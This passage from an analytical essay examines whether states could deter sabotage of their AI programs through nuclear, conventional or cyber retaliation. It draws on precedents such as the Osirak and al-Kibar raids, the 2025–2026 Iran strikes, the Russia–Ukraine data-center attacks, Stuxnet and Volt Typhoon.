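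Researchers have tested part of Sagan's argument on 1,001 American adults. In their scenario, North Korea attacked Okinawa with chemical weapons, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. Depending on the version, a fictional president had made no threat before the attack, had threatened an "overwhelming and devastating" response with all military options open, or had explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons. The president then retaliated with either nuclear or conventional weapons.

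After the vague threat, respondents did not punish the president for using only conventional weapons, and they disapproved more if he used nuclear ones. After the explicit threat, his approval fell if he chose conventional weapons. Neither threat made respondents more likely to want a nuclear strike.

So a vague threat like the one in American doctrine may leave a president free to back down, which also gives a saboteur reason to doubt it. An explicit promise to defend data centers with nuclear weapons would make backing down harder, but the president might then have to choose between humiliation and nuclear war over damaged computers. The experiment measured only domestic opinion, though. A president might worry more about allies and enemies, or might wrongly believe that voters would punish restraint.

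### Attacks on nuclear powers

States without nuclear weapons have attacked nuclear powers several times. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory, in 1982, and Britain recaptured them with conventional forces. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli troops in Sinai and the Golan Heights in 1973, when Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons. Arnan Azaryahu, an adviser to an Israeli minister, later said that on the second day of the war Defense Minister Moshe Dayan proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration, and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. If his account is right, Israel's government declined even to prepare a demonstration when it had reason to fear for the country's survival.

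Ukraine's attack on June 1, 2025 came closer to what nuclear doctrine describes. Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and launched them at air bases as far away as Siberia. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed around 10 of those. The aircraft hit included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia's doctrine has a clause about attacks that would disrupt a nuclear response, but Russia retaliated with conventional missiles and drones.

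The attack left Russia's submarines and land-based missiles untouched, so it did not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate against a nuclear strike. Russia had also been using the bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, which made them an ordinary target in an existing war. Still, if Russia did not use nuclear weapons after losing nuclear bombers, a saboteur might reasonably expect that a state would not use them after losing a data center.

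These cases can't show that nuclear threats never work. Attackers choose targets that they expect to get away with hitting. Argentina, for example, invaded the Falklands but did not bomb London. Attacks that nuclear weapons prevented are also missing from these cases, because they never happened.

### If the nation's survival were at stake

The best argument for expecting a nuclear response is that an AI program might matter far more than islands or bombers. If the saboteur's own program survived and soon produced superintelligence, the victim might permanently lose its independence and its nuclear deterrent. Its leaders could see the months after the sabotage as their last chance to act. People tend to believe nuclear threats made to defend a nation's survival.

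To see when this would change the victim's decision, suppose that eventual domination by the saboteur would be as bad for the victim as a large nuclear war, a loss of 10,000 units. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which a nuclear strike reduces the chance of that happening. The victim gains by striking if

$$50 + 10{,}000\,\delta > q \times L$$

For a large strike, $\delta$ would have to be more than 89.5 percentage points, which is hardly plausible. For the limited strike, 5.5 points would be enough. A leader who thought one low-yield weapon could stop the saboteur's program might believe $\delta$ was that large.

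But the limited strike was assumed to carry only a 1% risk of a large nuclear war. A strike on the saboteur's most valuable data centers, on its own soil, would surely be riskier. At a 20% risk, the expected loss rises to 2,500 units and the required reduction to 24.5 points. The victim would also have to compare the strike with a conventional attack on the same buildings. If conventional missiles could delay the saboteur almost as long, using a nuclear weapon would add great danger for very little benefit.

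The loss may not be permanent, either. If rebuilding takes a year or two and superintelligence is five years away, the victim can recover, while a nuclear exchange might destroy its chance to recover. Waiting would look fatal only if the saboteur were very close to building superintelligence, and the victim would have to be confident of that forecast before risking its cities. If the sabotage killed nobody, the victim's leaders would also not face the public anger that might otherwise push them towards war.

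A second version of the argument, which needs no forecast about superintelligence, is that sabotage might look like the start of an attack on the victim's nuclear forces. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* warns that a state could mistake spying for a cyberattack, or find that malware had spread by accident from other systems to nuclear-related ones. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that entangled, complex networks raise the risk of unintended escalation. An AI data center that supported missile warning could cause the same confusion if it failed during a crisis.

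Even then, a deliberate nuclear response is doubtful. Defense One's *How to Keep a Cyberattack from Turning into Nuclear War?* (2018) argues that nuclear retaliation would not be credible even if North Korea attacked American nuclear command systems. In the wargame, the vulnerable teams also mostly became more cautious. But 81% of all teams put their nuclear forces on alert in the second scenario, which leaves less time to correct a mistake. A saboteur that feared such a mistake would have good reason to avoid acting during military crises or tampering with any computers that might support nuclear warning, but it could still corrupt a commercial training run outside a crisis.

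## Could it answer with conventional force?

A victim that is afraid to use nuclear weapons can still retaliate with bombers, missiles and drones, and it can choose how hard to hit. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programs, in which one state wrecked another's most prized technical project because it feared what the project might produce. Israel did this to Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States did it to Iran in June 2025 and again from February 2026.

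### What Iraq, Syria and Iran did after the bombing

On June 7, 1981, Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Iraq took its case to the UN Security Council, which unanimously condemned Israel. Iraq did not use force. It was almost nine months into a war with Iran, whose aircraft had bombed the site the previous September, and its missiles could not reach Israel. Ten years later, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel, aiming a few at the reactor at Dimona. Revenge was probably a minor motive by then. Saddam Hussein mainly wanted to provoke Israel into joining the war, which might have driven Arab states out of the coalition against him.

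Historians still disagree about how long the raid delayed Iraq. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that it forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, uranium enrichment, but also led it to start a secret weapons program. By 1991 thousands of people worked on that program. A victim of AI sabotage might also rebuild in secret instead of retaliating, though a large data center is much harder to hide than Iraq's workshops were.

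On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar in the Syrian desert. The International Atomic Energy Agency later judged that it was very likely a nuclear reactor. Syria lost the whole project, and no evidence has emerged that it started another. Yet it did not strike back. It cleared the rubble, put up a new building on the site and denied that it had ever had a reactor. Israel's silence made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad to avoid a fight he would have lost, because he did not have to back down publicly. Retaliation would also have drawn attention to a reactor that Syria had hidden from inspectors.

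By contrast, when Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, missile bases and commanders on June 13, 2025, Iran fired back the same day. The Israeli campaign also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. Over 12 days, Iran launched roughly 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones at Israel, killing about 30 people. One attack wrecked laboratories at the Weizmann Institute, a leading Israeli research center, which many observers saw as retaliation for the killing of the scientists.

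The United States joined in on June 22. Its bombers hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at a nuclear complex at Isfahan. The next day Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. It gave warning beforehand, the Americans had already moved most of their aircraft, and nobody was hurt. Iranian officials said they had fired as many missiles as the United States had dropped bombs. Iran seems to have wanted to show that it had hit back while giving Washington a reason to stop, and a ceasefire began within a day. An early American intelligence estimate was that the strikes had delayed Iran's program by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years.

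Neither reply prevented the next attack. On February 28, 2026, eight months after the ceasefire, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. This time Iran retaliated much more broadly. Within about a day it was firing on Israel and on Gulf states that host American forces, and it later restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Its leaders probably saw little point in restraint once the attackers had struck far more than the nuclear program. Estimates of how much further the war delayed that program are little better than guesses, because international inspectors had not returned to the bombed enrichment plants before it began.

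The simplest explanation for these differences is that Iran could reach its attackers, while Iraq and Syria had no good way to hurt Israel. China and the United States can reach each other's forces, so if one of them openly bombed the other's data centers, Iran in 2025 is probably the better guide. A corrupted training run is more like al-Kibar, since the victim could pretend nothing had happened. But this is a sample of only three states, all weaker than their attackers and without nuclear weapons, and the attackers chose when to strike. Still, there is some evidence that retaliation can stay conventional, since Israel, despite its presumed nuclear arsenal, used only conventional weapons in return for hundreds of Iranian missiles.

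### Data centers become targets

In March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, the drones damaged the buildings, disrupted the power supply, and set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage. In September, Amazon concluded that it could not restore access to data that customers had kept only at two of the facilities. Most customers had already resumed work elsewhere from backups or copies. The United States was already bombing Iran when the drones struck, so it is impossible to identify a separate American response to the damage.

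The war in Ukraine offers a clearer example of an exchange of strikes. Russia began a campaign against Ukrainian data centers on September 23, 2026, and within about two weeks had damaged or destroyed sites belonging to at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). The Russian Defense Ministry said the sites processed intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Russia wanted to cut off the networks that carry air-raid alerts.

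In October Ukraine began hitting data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) and The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026) describe the Russian strikes in the table below. Antoniuk's *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (2026) describes the Ukrainian ones.

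| Date in 2026 | Attacker | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 25 | Russia | Datagroup, Kyiv | Damage, but services continued from backup sites |
| September 26 | Russia | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Shutdown; several television channels lost their broadcasts |
| October 7–8 | Ukraine | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire and complete shutdown |
| October 9 | Ukraine | Yandex, Kaluga | Damage to part of the site |
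| October 11 | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete shutdown |
| October 19 | Russia | Datagroup | Destruction beyond repair |

After the strike on Sasovo, President Volodymyr Zelensky told journalists that Russia had been hitting Ukraine's data centers and added, "We hit back," according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026). The drones had landed on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that also serves defense companies, so at first it was unclear whether Ukraine had meant to hit the plant or the data center. Strikes on two more Yandex sites within three days made it fairly clear that the data center was the target. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, calls this the first time Ukraine had included Russian companies' data centers in its campaign against Russia's economy.

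No other attack so far has come as close to sabotaging a national AI program. Yandex trains its models on three supercomputers, two at Sasovo and one at Vladimir, and their fate was still uncertain on October 12, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). They use A100 chips from the American company Nvidia, and sanctions make these chips hard for Russia to replace. But the most powerful of the three, Chervonenkis, had already fallen from 19th in the world rankings in 2021 to somewhere between 101st and 200th. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to have almost no effect on the global AI race, because Russia may be three to five years behind the United States and China.

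Ordinary Russians felt the damage more. Some people could not access their money, taxi and delivery apps failed as far away as Kyrgyzstan, and people with diabetes had trouble with glucose monitoring services. Experts told Euronews that repairs could take months or years (*Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities*, 2026). Russia had little spare capacity, since customers already occupied nearly 90% of its available cloud resources, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) adds that the AI industry was already short of chips and electricity. A victim that lost a data center used for both public services and AI training would have to choose which to restore first.

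### What Russia did next

Russia continued its attacks, and eight days after the strike on Vladimir, one of its ballistic missiles destroyed the Datagroup site. Ukraine also continued, and by October 23 its drones had hit a data center belonging to Sber, Russia's largest bank, and a server farm belonging to the social network VKontakte. On October 20, Heins (2026), in *Data center in occupied Donetsk destroyed, expert says*, reported the loss of another site in Russian-held territory. Retaliation in kind, meaning against the same sort of target, did not stop either side's attacks in October.

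This is a poor test of deterrence between states at peace. Russia and Ukraine were already bombing each other's power plants, railways and refineries, so each new strike on a data center added little to the harm of carrying on. Russia had no reason to think Ukraine would call off its other strikes if the data centers were left alone. Ukraine may also have cared more about disrupting the Russian economy than about changing Russia's behavior, despite what Zelensky said. The exchange also shows only what happened after a punishment, and a clear threat in August might have worked better or made no difference.

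Russia, a nuclear power, lost the use of the site that housed its leading technology company's best AI supercomputer, and it responded with the same kinds of conventional weapons it had already been using.

Attacks on data centers have become common in these wars. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by CEOBS, a group that studies the environmental effects of conflict, cites a conservative count of 27 by October 17, 2026. It also describes a failed arson attempt the next day at a data center in Vilnius, Lithuania, which some people blamed on Russia. That attempt is closer to peacetime sabotage than anything in Ukraine or the Gulf, but the arsonists were probably targeting equipment for the Starlink satellite network. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (2026), the historian Phillips O'Brien predicts that all sides will almost certainly attack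 data centers in conflicts short of war as they learn how important these sites are.

None of the sites hit in 2026 was training the world's most advanced models. *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026) describes the Gulf sites that Iran damaged as non-AI data centers, and Yandex was far behind the leading AI developers. The attackers were trying to hurt an enemy's economy or armed forces in a war, and there is no sign that they feared what the data centers might soon produce. The attacks are therefore weak evidence about how a great power would respond if a rival blocked its attempt to build superintelligence.

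### Iran's threat to hit AI data centers

Iran has tried to deter an attack on itself by threatening data centers. In October 2026 Mohsen Rezaei, the head of its Supreme National Security Council, warned that Iran might attack data centers, AI facilities and communications cables in the Middle East if heavy fighting resumed, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). A preliminary agreement to end the war had collapsed in June, within days of its signing, and negotiations were going badly.

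Rezaei went further in a CNN interview broadcast on November 30. "This time we will also target artificial intelligence data centers," he said, and he predicted that the American capital market would collapse. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) quotes him as saying "the heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet."

This is also cross-domain deterrence, but Iran threatens AI facilities to prevent a conventional war, whereas a state deterring sabotage would threaten conventional force, among other things, to protect its AI facilities. Iran's threat is fairly believable because it hit data centers in the same region in March and the targets are within range of cheap drones. Iran also risks little from retaliation in kind, since it has no comparable AI industry to lose.

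How much the threat frightens Washington is unclear. Rezaei surely exaggerated when he said that every American family would suffer, since most American AI computing is in the United States. As of early December the United States had not resumed full-scale war, but it had many other reasons to hesitate. The threat may have more effect on investment. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Iran explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus of about ten square miles, and that the project is reportedly under review. Landymore describes many posts in which Americans jokingly asked Iran to bomb the data centers in their own neighborhoods. A government might find it hard to rally public support for a war over buildings that many voters dislike.

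### Trading data centers with China

If China destroyed a leading American data center, the United States could bomb a Chinese one. Other governments would easily see how the two attacks were connected, and casualties would probably be low because data centers have few staff for their size. No one was hurt at Sasovo or Kaluga, or at the Datagroup site that Russia destroyed in October. But the leader in AI has far more to lose if the exchange continues.

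Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, provides a way to measure this. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing power of a large site that the Chinese company Huawei has built at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, used them to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use, and worked out which chips Huawei would have had when each building opened. They put the site's computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000.

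Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts SpaceX's Colossus 2 site in Memphis, Tennessee, at about 1.1 million H100 equivalents. Horinger therefore has about 7% as much computing power, or 13% at the top of the range.

Horinger is one of the largest AI data centers in China. Only two of the other leading candidates that Cottier and Bye examined were likely to match or slightly exceed it. If all three were the same size, the United States could remove less than a quarter as much computing power by destroying them all as China could by destroying Colossus 2. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips, the main type at Horinger. Each is equivalent to about three-quarters of an H100, so together they equal roughly 690,000 H100s, which is also less than Colossus 2. China has other chips as well.

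One strike on Colossus 2 would interrupt the work of several companies, because Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use it too. Other targets are about as large. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists an Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle that draws slightly more power and OpenAI's site at Abilene, which draws slightly less. The gap between Colossus 2 and the Chinese site is narrower in cost. Colossus 2 cost about $35.8 billion, while Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Chinese site cost $6.4 billion.

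The size of single sites does not settle who wins an exchange, since the United States also has more of them. Let $M$ be the leader's total computing power and $N$ its rival's, and let $m$ and $n$ be what each loses. The leader's relative advantage shrinks if

$$\frac{M-m}{N-n} < \frac{M}{N}, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad \frac{m}{M} > \frac{n}{N}$$

The ratio between the two sides depends on the share each loses, but the absolute gap can shrink even when the shares are equal. Suppose the leader has 100 units and the rival has 20, and each destroys a fifth of what the other has. The leader still has five times as much, but its lead has dropped from 80 units to 64. If they continue until neither has anything left, the rival will have lost 20 units to eliminate a lead of 80.

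A rival that fears American superintelligence might well accept that trade, because halting both programs would still stop the United States from building it first. The threat of retaliation in kind should work better against a saboteur that wants to win the race itself, because it would lose the lead it had hoped to gain.

The invented example used earlier can show how much difference this makes. The saboteur expected to gain 60 units on average and saw a 35% chance that the victim would both identify it and strike back with conventional weapons. The example assumed that it would keep its gains even then. Let $\varphi$ be the share of the gain that the retaliation cancels. With $a$, $r$, $s$ and $B$ as before, the direct damage $C$ that the victim must threaten is

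$$C > sB\left(\frac{1}{ar} - \varphi\right)$$

For a saboteur driven by fear, $\varphi$ is about 0, and the victim has to threaten more than 171 units of damage. If the saboteur is driven by ambition, a thorough strike on its data centers might bring $\varphi$ close to 1, which would lower the threshold to 111. The conventional retaliation in the example would do 150 units of damage, so threatening it would deter the ambitious saboteur but not the fearful one. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive a government has, and it may well have both.

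China would also find it harder to replace what it lost. Chinese companies are short of high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's domestic supply in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Damage that would delay the United States by a year might therefore delay China for longer. This strengthens the threat mostly if China hopes to win, because a China that only wants to stop the United States could accept a long delay of its own.

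Threatening to retaliate in kind is least useful to the state with the most valuable data centers. If the United States were the saboteur, the threat would suit China much better, because China could threaten to destroy far more American computing power than the United States could destroy in China. Rezaei's threat to the Gulf data centers follows the same logic.

### Striking a nuclear power's homeland

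Horinger is several hundred kilometers inland. To hit it with conventional weapons, the United States would have to send bombers or cruise missiles through Chinese air defenses, which it might have to attack first. Many American bombers and some types of missile can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and Chinese radar operators could not tell which kind was coming. In 2021 American analysts identified a field of silos for intercontinental missiles near Ordos, which is also in Inner Mongolia, roughly 300 kilometers west of Horinger. Chinese officers who saw American weapons heading for the region would have to consider that the target might be China's nuclear force.

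Striking Memphis would be even harder for China. It has few conventional weapons that can reach Tennessee, and a conventionally armed intercontinental missile looks the same in flight as a nuclear one. Smuggled drones, like those Ukraine used against Russian air bases in 2025, would avoid this problem. Zelensky said that Ukraine's operation took about a year and a half to prepare. A state could prepare something similar in peacetime, but it would have to keep the plan secret, so the plan could not deter anyone.

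Even a small risk of nuclear war can make retaliation a bad choice. In the invented units used earlier, retaliation was worth 50, and a large nuclear war would be a loss of 10,000 for the victim. If a strike on the saboteur's homeland had even a 1% chance of leading to such a war, that risk alone would add 100 to the victim's expected loss.

The 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan is some evidence that nuclear powers can strike each other's territory without reaching that point. In April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any part in it. On May 7 India bombed sites inside Pakistan, and over the next few days each country attacked the other's air bases with missiles and drones. They agreed to a ceasefire on May 10. India had retaliated openly for a covert attack whose sponsor was in dispute.

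India's case differs greatly from retaliation for AI sabotage. India was responding to the murder of civilians, and it had sent aircraft into Pakistan after an earlier attack in 2019, so each side had some idea of what to expect. The United States and China have never bombed each other's homelands. After India hit an air base near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, American officials pressed both countries to stop. No outside power could put the same pressure on Washington and Beijing.

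### Targets away from the homeland

A victim could lower the risk by striking targets outside the saboteur's main territory. The United States could strike Chinese warships at sea, for example, or China's base in Djibouti or its artificial islands in the South China Sea. China could strike American ships or the American bases in Japan, though attacking the bases would also bring Japan into the conflict. Threatening any of these targets would make sense against a saboteur that cares little about its own AI program but a great deal about its navy.

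These targets have people in them, however. A warship may have a crew of several hundred, and killing them over the loss of some computers would look like a large escalation to everyone except perhaps the victim. The saboteur's government would then face an angry public, which the victim's government may never have faced over the sabotage. Striking a data center in the saboteur's own territory would kill fewer people but be more dangerous. Bombing the data centers that Chinese companies rent overseas would avoid Chinese territory, but it would mean attacking a country, such as Malaysia, that had no part in the sabotage.

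The victim could give a warning before striking, as Iran did at Al Udeid, so that the saboteur could evacuate the target. This keeps the risk of escalation low and shows that the victim is willing to act. But it also prevents most of the damage, and a saboteur that expected to lose only an empty runway would have little reason to call off its attack. A stronger threat would need a target that is valuable, nearly empty and far from the saboteur's homeland and nuclear forces, such as an uncrewed military ship or an unoccupied radar station. Few such targets exist, and losing one would hardly outweigh the benefit of delaying a rival's AI program by a year.

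## Could it answer with cyberattacks?

A victim that won't risk bombing the saboteur's territory can still attack its computers. Iran's case is the closest precedent. The United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment with the Stuxnet worm, and Iranian hackers later attacked American banks and a Saudi oil company. None of this led to open war at the time.

### What Stuxnet cost Iran

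The plant at Natanz enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges, tubes that spin at supersonic speed. Its control systems had no internet connection, so Stuxnet probably came in on a removable drive that an unsuspecting worker plugged in. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, describe how the malware took over the controllers that set the motors' speed. For 15 minutes it drove the motors towards a speed at which the aluminum rotors would fly apart, then returned them to normal. About 27 days later it slowed them down for 50 minutes, and after another 27 days it started again. It also switched off the alarms. The operators saw only that centrifuges were breaking, which had always happened fairly often.

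Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the number installed at the peak, but the plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months. Albright and colleagues could not rule out badly made parts as the cause of the breakage. Dawn reported that they concluded in a later analysis that the attack had delayed the plant's expansion and used up scarce spare machines.

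Estimates of Stuxnet's damage to Iran's nuclear program differ widely. *Iran's Cyber Threat* (Anderson and Sadjadpour) puts the setback at more than a year. The Cato Institute points out that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013, and quotes Jon Lindsay's view that Stuxnet caused a temporary slowdown at best. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) argues that Iran may even have benefited on balance. The first two views are partly compatible, because a plant can expand more slowly than planned and still produce more every year.

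Rebecca Slayton, a professor of science and technology studies, estimated that Stuxnet cost the attackers hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. But both sides seem to have valued Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year, so neither was likely to care much about those sums. A state that sabotages an AI program to gain time would probably be just as willing to spend more on the attack than it costs the target.

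### Iran's reply

The attacks on American banks were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with so much traffic that customers can't reach it. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians* gives the fullest account, though it consists of allegations. The attacks began around December 2011, became almost weekly in September 2012 and continued until about May 2013. They hit 46 companies on more than 176 days, locked hundreds of thousands of customers out of their accounts, and cost the banks tens of millions of dollars. Prosecutors say the seven men charged worked for two Iranian companies that the Revolutionary Guards sponsored.

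On August 15, 2012, malware called Shamoon hit Saudi Aramco, the world's largest oil company. It overwrote the hard drives of tens of thousands of computers with a picture of a burning American flag. Anderson and Sadjadpour estimated the damage at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

The best evidence that Iran was retaliating is *Iran Current Topics, Interaction with GCHQ*, a secret briefing paper from April 2013 by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. NSA analysts wrote that intercepts showed the bank attacks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector, and that senior Iranian officials knew about the attacks. Edward Snowden leaked the paper, according to The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015), so the analysts had not written it to sway the public. But they did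 not quote the intercepts, and "Western activities" could include the killing of Iranian nuclear scientists as well as Stuxnet.

The link between Stuxnet and the Aramco attack is weaker. In April 2012 malware had wiped computers at Iran's oil ministry and national oil company, reportedly in an Israeli operation. When the NSA's analysts discussed Aramco, they mentioned that attack and not Stuxnet. Anderson and Sadjadpour also think the April attack may have been the motive. Iran seems to have copied the method. Any saboteur that uses malware runs this risk, because the victim can study the malware and build something similar.

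Iran began attacking banks about two years after the breakage at Natanz, and the attacks became weekly only after more than two and a half years. The response may have been slow partly because Iran did not know at first what had broken its machines. It also had to rely on small groups of hackers, most of them closer to amateurs than to a professional intelligence service.

Iran also chose easier targets. Anderson and Sadjadpour note that American government networks were mostly too well defended for Iranian hackers, but Saudi companies were not, so Iran could punish an American ally when it couldn't do much harm to the United States. A victim of AI sabotage might do the same. But the prospect of harm to its allies or banks may worry a saboteur less than the prospect of losing something it needs for its own AI program.

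Iran's cyberattacks probably deterred no one. Iran reported further cyberattacks on its own central bank and oil platforms later in 2012. Hostile operations between the two countries declined after the 2015 nuclear agreement, and the agreement explains that decline better than fear of Iranian hackers does. The banks also improved their defenses, and a fourth round of attacks in July 2013 had little visible effect. The banks lost less than 1% of what Slayton estimates the nuclear program was worth to each side in a single year.

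### Why cyber threats are hard to believe

A cyber threat detailed enough to be believed can show the target what to repair. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, compare this with Pearl Harbor. Japan couldn't have threatened the United States by revealing its plan to attack, because the Americans would have moved their ships. The problem is especially severe for hackers, because a flaw that nobody else knows about can sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars but is worth almost nothing once it is public. Stuxnet took years to develop, and engineers patched the weaknesses it used within weeks of its discovery.

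The saboteur therefore has two doubts about a cyber threat. Let $b$ be the chance, in its eyes, that the victim really has the access it claims, and $w$ the chance that the access will still work after the saboteur has heard the threat and searched its networks. With $a$, $r$ and $C$ as before, the expected punishment is

$$a \times r \times b \times w \times C$$

The more the victim reveals, the higher $b$ is and the lower $w$ is. Suppose a bare boast gives $b = 0.1$ and $w = 0.9$, and full technical proof gives $b = 0.9$ and $w = 0.1$. In both cases, the threat keeps only 9% of its force. A hint that puts both at 0.5 keeps 25%. Suppose also that the chance of attribution is 70%, as before, and that the victim is 90% likely to retaliate, since hacking is less dangerous than bombing. A saboteur that expects to gain 60 units would then hold back only if the threatened cyberattack would do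 more than 381 units of damage. The threshold for conventional strikes was 171 units, even though the victim was less likely to carry them out.

Even a secret capability may fail, for reasons collected in *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026). An attacker has to get into a network long before it does any damage, and a routine software update can shut the attacker out. The scholar Lennart Maschmeyer argues that hackers who try to improve one of speed, force and control usually lose some of the other two. In 2022 Russia attacked Ukraine's communications and energy networks as its troops invaded, but the Ukrainians recovered quickly. The Pentagon conceded in 2023 that cyber weapons held in reserve or used alone deter very little.

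A victim with no access to the saboteur's networks on the day of the sabotage might need months or years to get it.

Uncertainty can also make an attacker careful. Some participants in the Livermore seminar that Vince summarized thought that states tend to underestimate their own cyber forces and overestimate their rivals', which discourages large attacks. Gartzke and Lindsay allow that a reputation for skill may have a similar effect. The United States probably gained such a reputation from the exposure of Stuxnet and the Snowden leaks, although officials hated both disclosures. This has clearly not stopped rivals from breaking into American networks, but a reputation for skill might discourage a saboteur from destroying a whole data center.

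### What a cyber response has in its favor

Cyberattacks can range from annoying a company to shutting down a steel mill, and the attacker can often choose how much damage to do. Bahrami and colleagues describe a series of operations against Iran that they attribute to Israel. In October 2021, hackers disabled about 80% of Iran's gas stations, but deliberately spared some and warned the emergency services. In June 2022, they caused a fire at a steel mill after checking on the mill's own cameras that nobody was on the factory floor. In December 2023, after Iran had had two years to improve its security, they disabled about 70% of the gas stations.

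The second attack on the gas stations matters most for deterrence, because a target that has been hit once and knows it can be hit again needs no technical proof of the attacker's capability. A state can therefore make a threat credible without revealing a capability, but only if it has already used one. The operations may also have achieved little, since Bahrami and colleagues found no confirmed change in Iran's behavior.

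It also helps that a state can deny a cyberattack. Iran's hackers posed as independent activists, which gave the government a way to deny responsibility, but they also made the attacks as visible as possible. A saboteur punished this way can work out the reason without having to admit it in public. Surveys and wargames also suggest that people are slow to answer cyberattacks with military force. This gives cyberattacks an advantage over missiles for a victim that fears escalation, although the victim must still identify the saboteur first.

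### Access as a warning

A state can also break into a rival's infrastructure, do no damage and wait. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, has entered the networks of power, water, transport and communications companies in Guam and the mainland United States since mid-2021. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports the assessment that the group was preparing to disrupt vital services in a conflict over Taiwan. Microsoft reached a similar conclusion in 2023, but with only medium confidence.

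Analysts disagree about whether China wanted the United States to discover the intrusions. The hackers hid their tracks for years, which suggests they were not trying to send a message. But once the Americans had discovered the access, it could still work as a warning. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and that the Americans present took this as a threat. *The Cyber Gap*, by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, argues that the hacking gives China leverage in peacetime as well as a weapon in war, and that the United States lacks a credible deterrent against it.

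The companies have found it hard to throw the hackers out, so discovery hasn't ended the threat, although Gartzke and Lindsay's argument implies that it should have. In *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, DiMolfetta (2026) describes new research on a three-year operation against government, defense and infrastructure networks. Sources told him that it had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. If a target can't be sure that it has removed every intruder, $w$ stays fairly high even after $b$ has risen. So China could threaten to answer American sabotage with cyberattacks more believably than most states could.

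Carrying out such a threat would still be drastic. Cutting off a city's water in retaliation for a corrupted training run would endanger people who had nothing to do with the sabotage, and the United States might well treat it as an armed attack. A smaller disruption, such as a few hours without power in one district, would be easier to justify, but the United States could also ignore it much more easily.

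Iran has openly threatened to retaliate with cyberattacks. Combs (2026) reported the warning in August, in *Iran warns of hacks and global internet cuts if US strikes resume*, soon after cyberattacks on American water systems. But the United States had little reason to expect that holding back would prevent cyberattacks. In June, when the two countries had a preliminary peace deal, American officials still expected the hacking to continue, and one called it "definitely part of warfare that keeps going," according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Peace deal unlikely to stem Iran's hackers, US officials say*. China and the United States have the same difficulty because they constantly spy on each other's networks, so neither can easily promise to stay out in return for the other's restraint.

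### What recent AI changes

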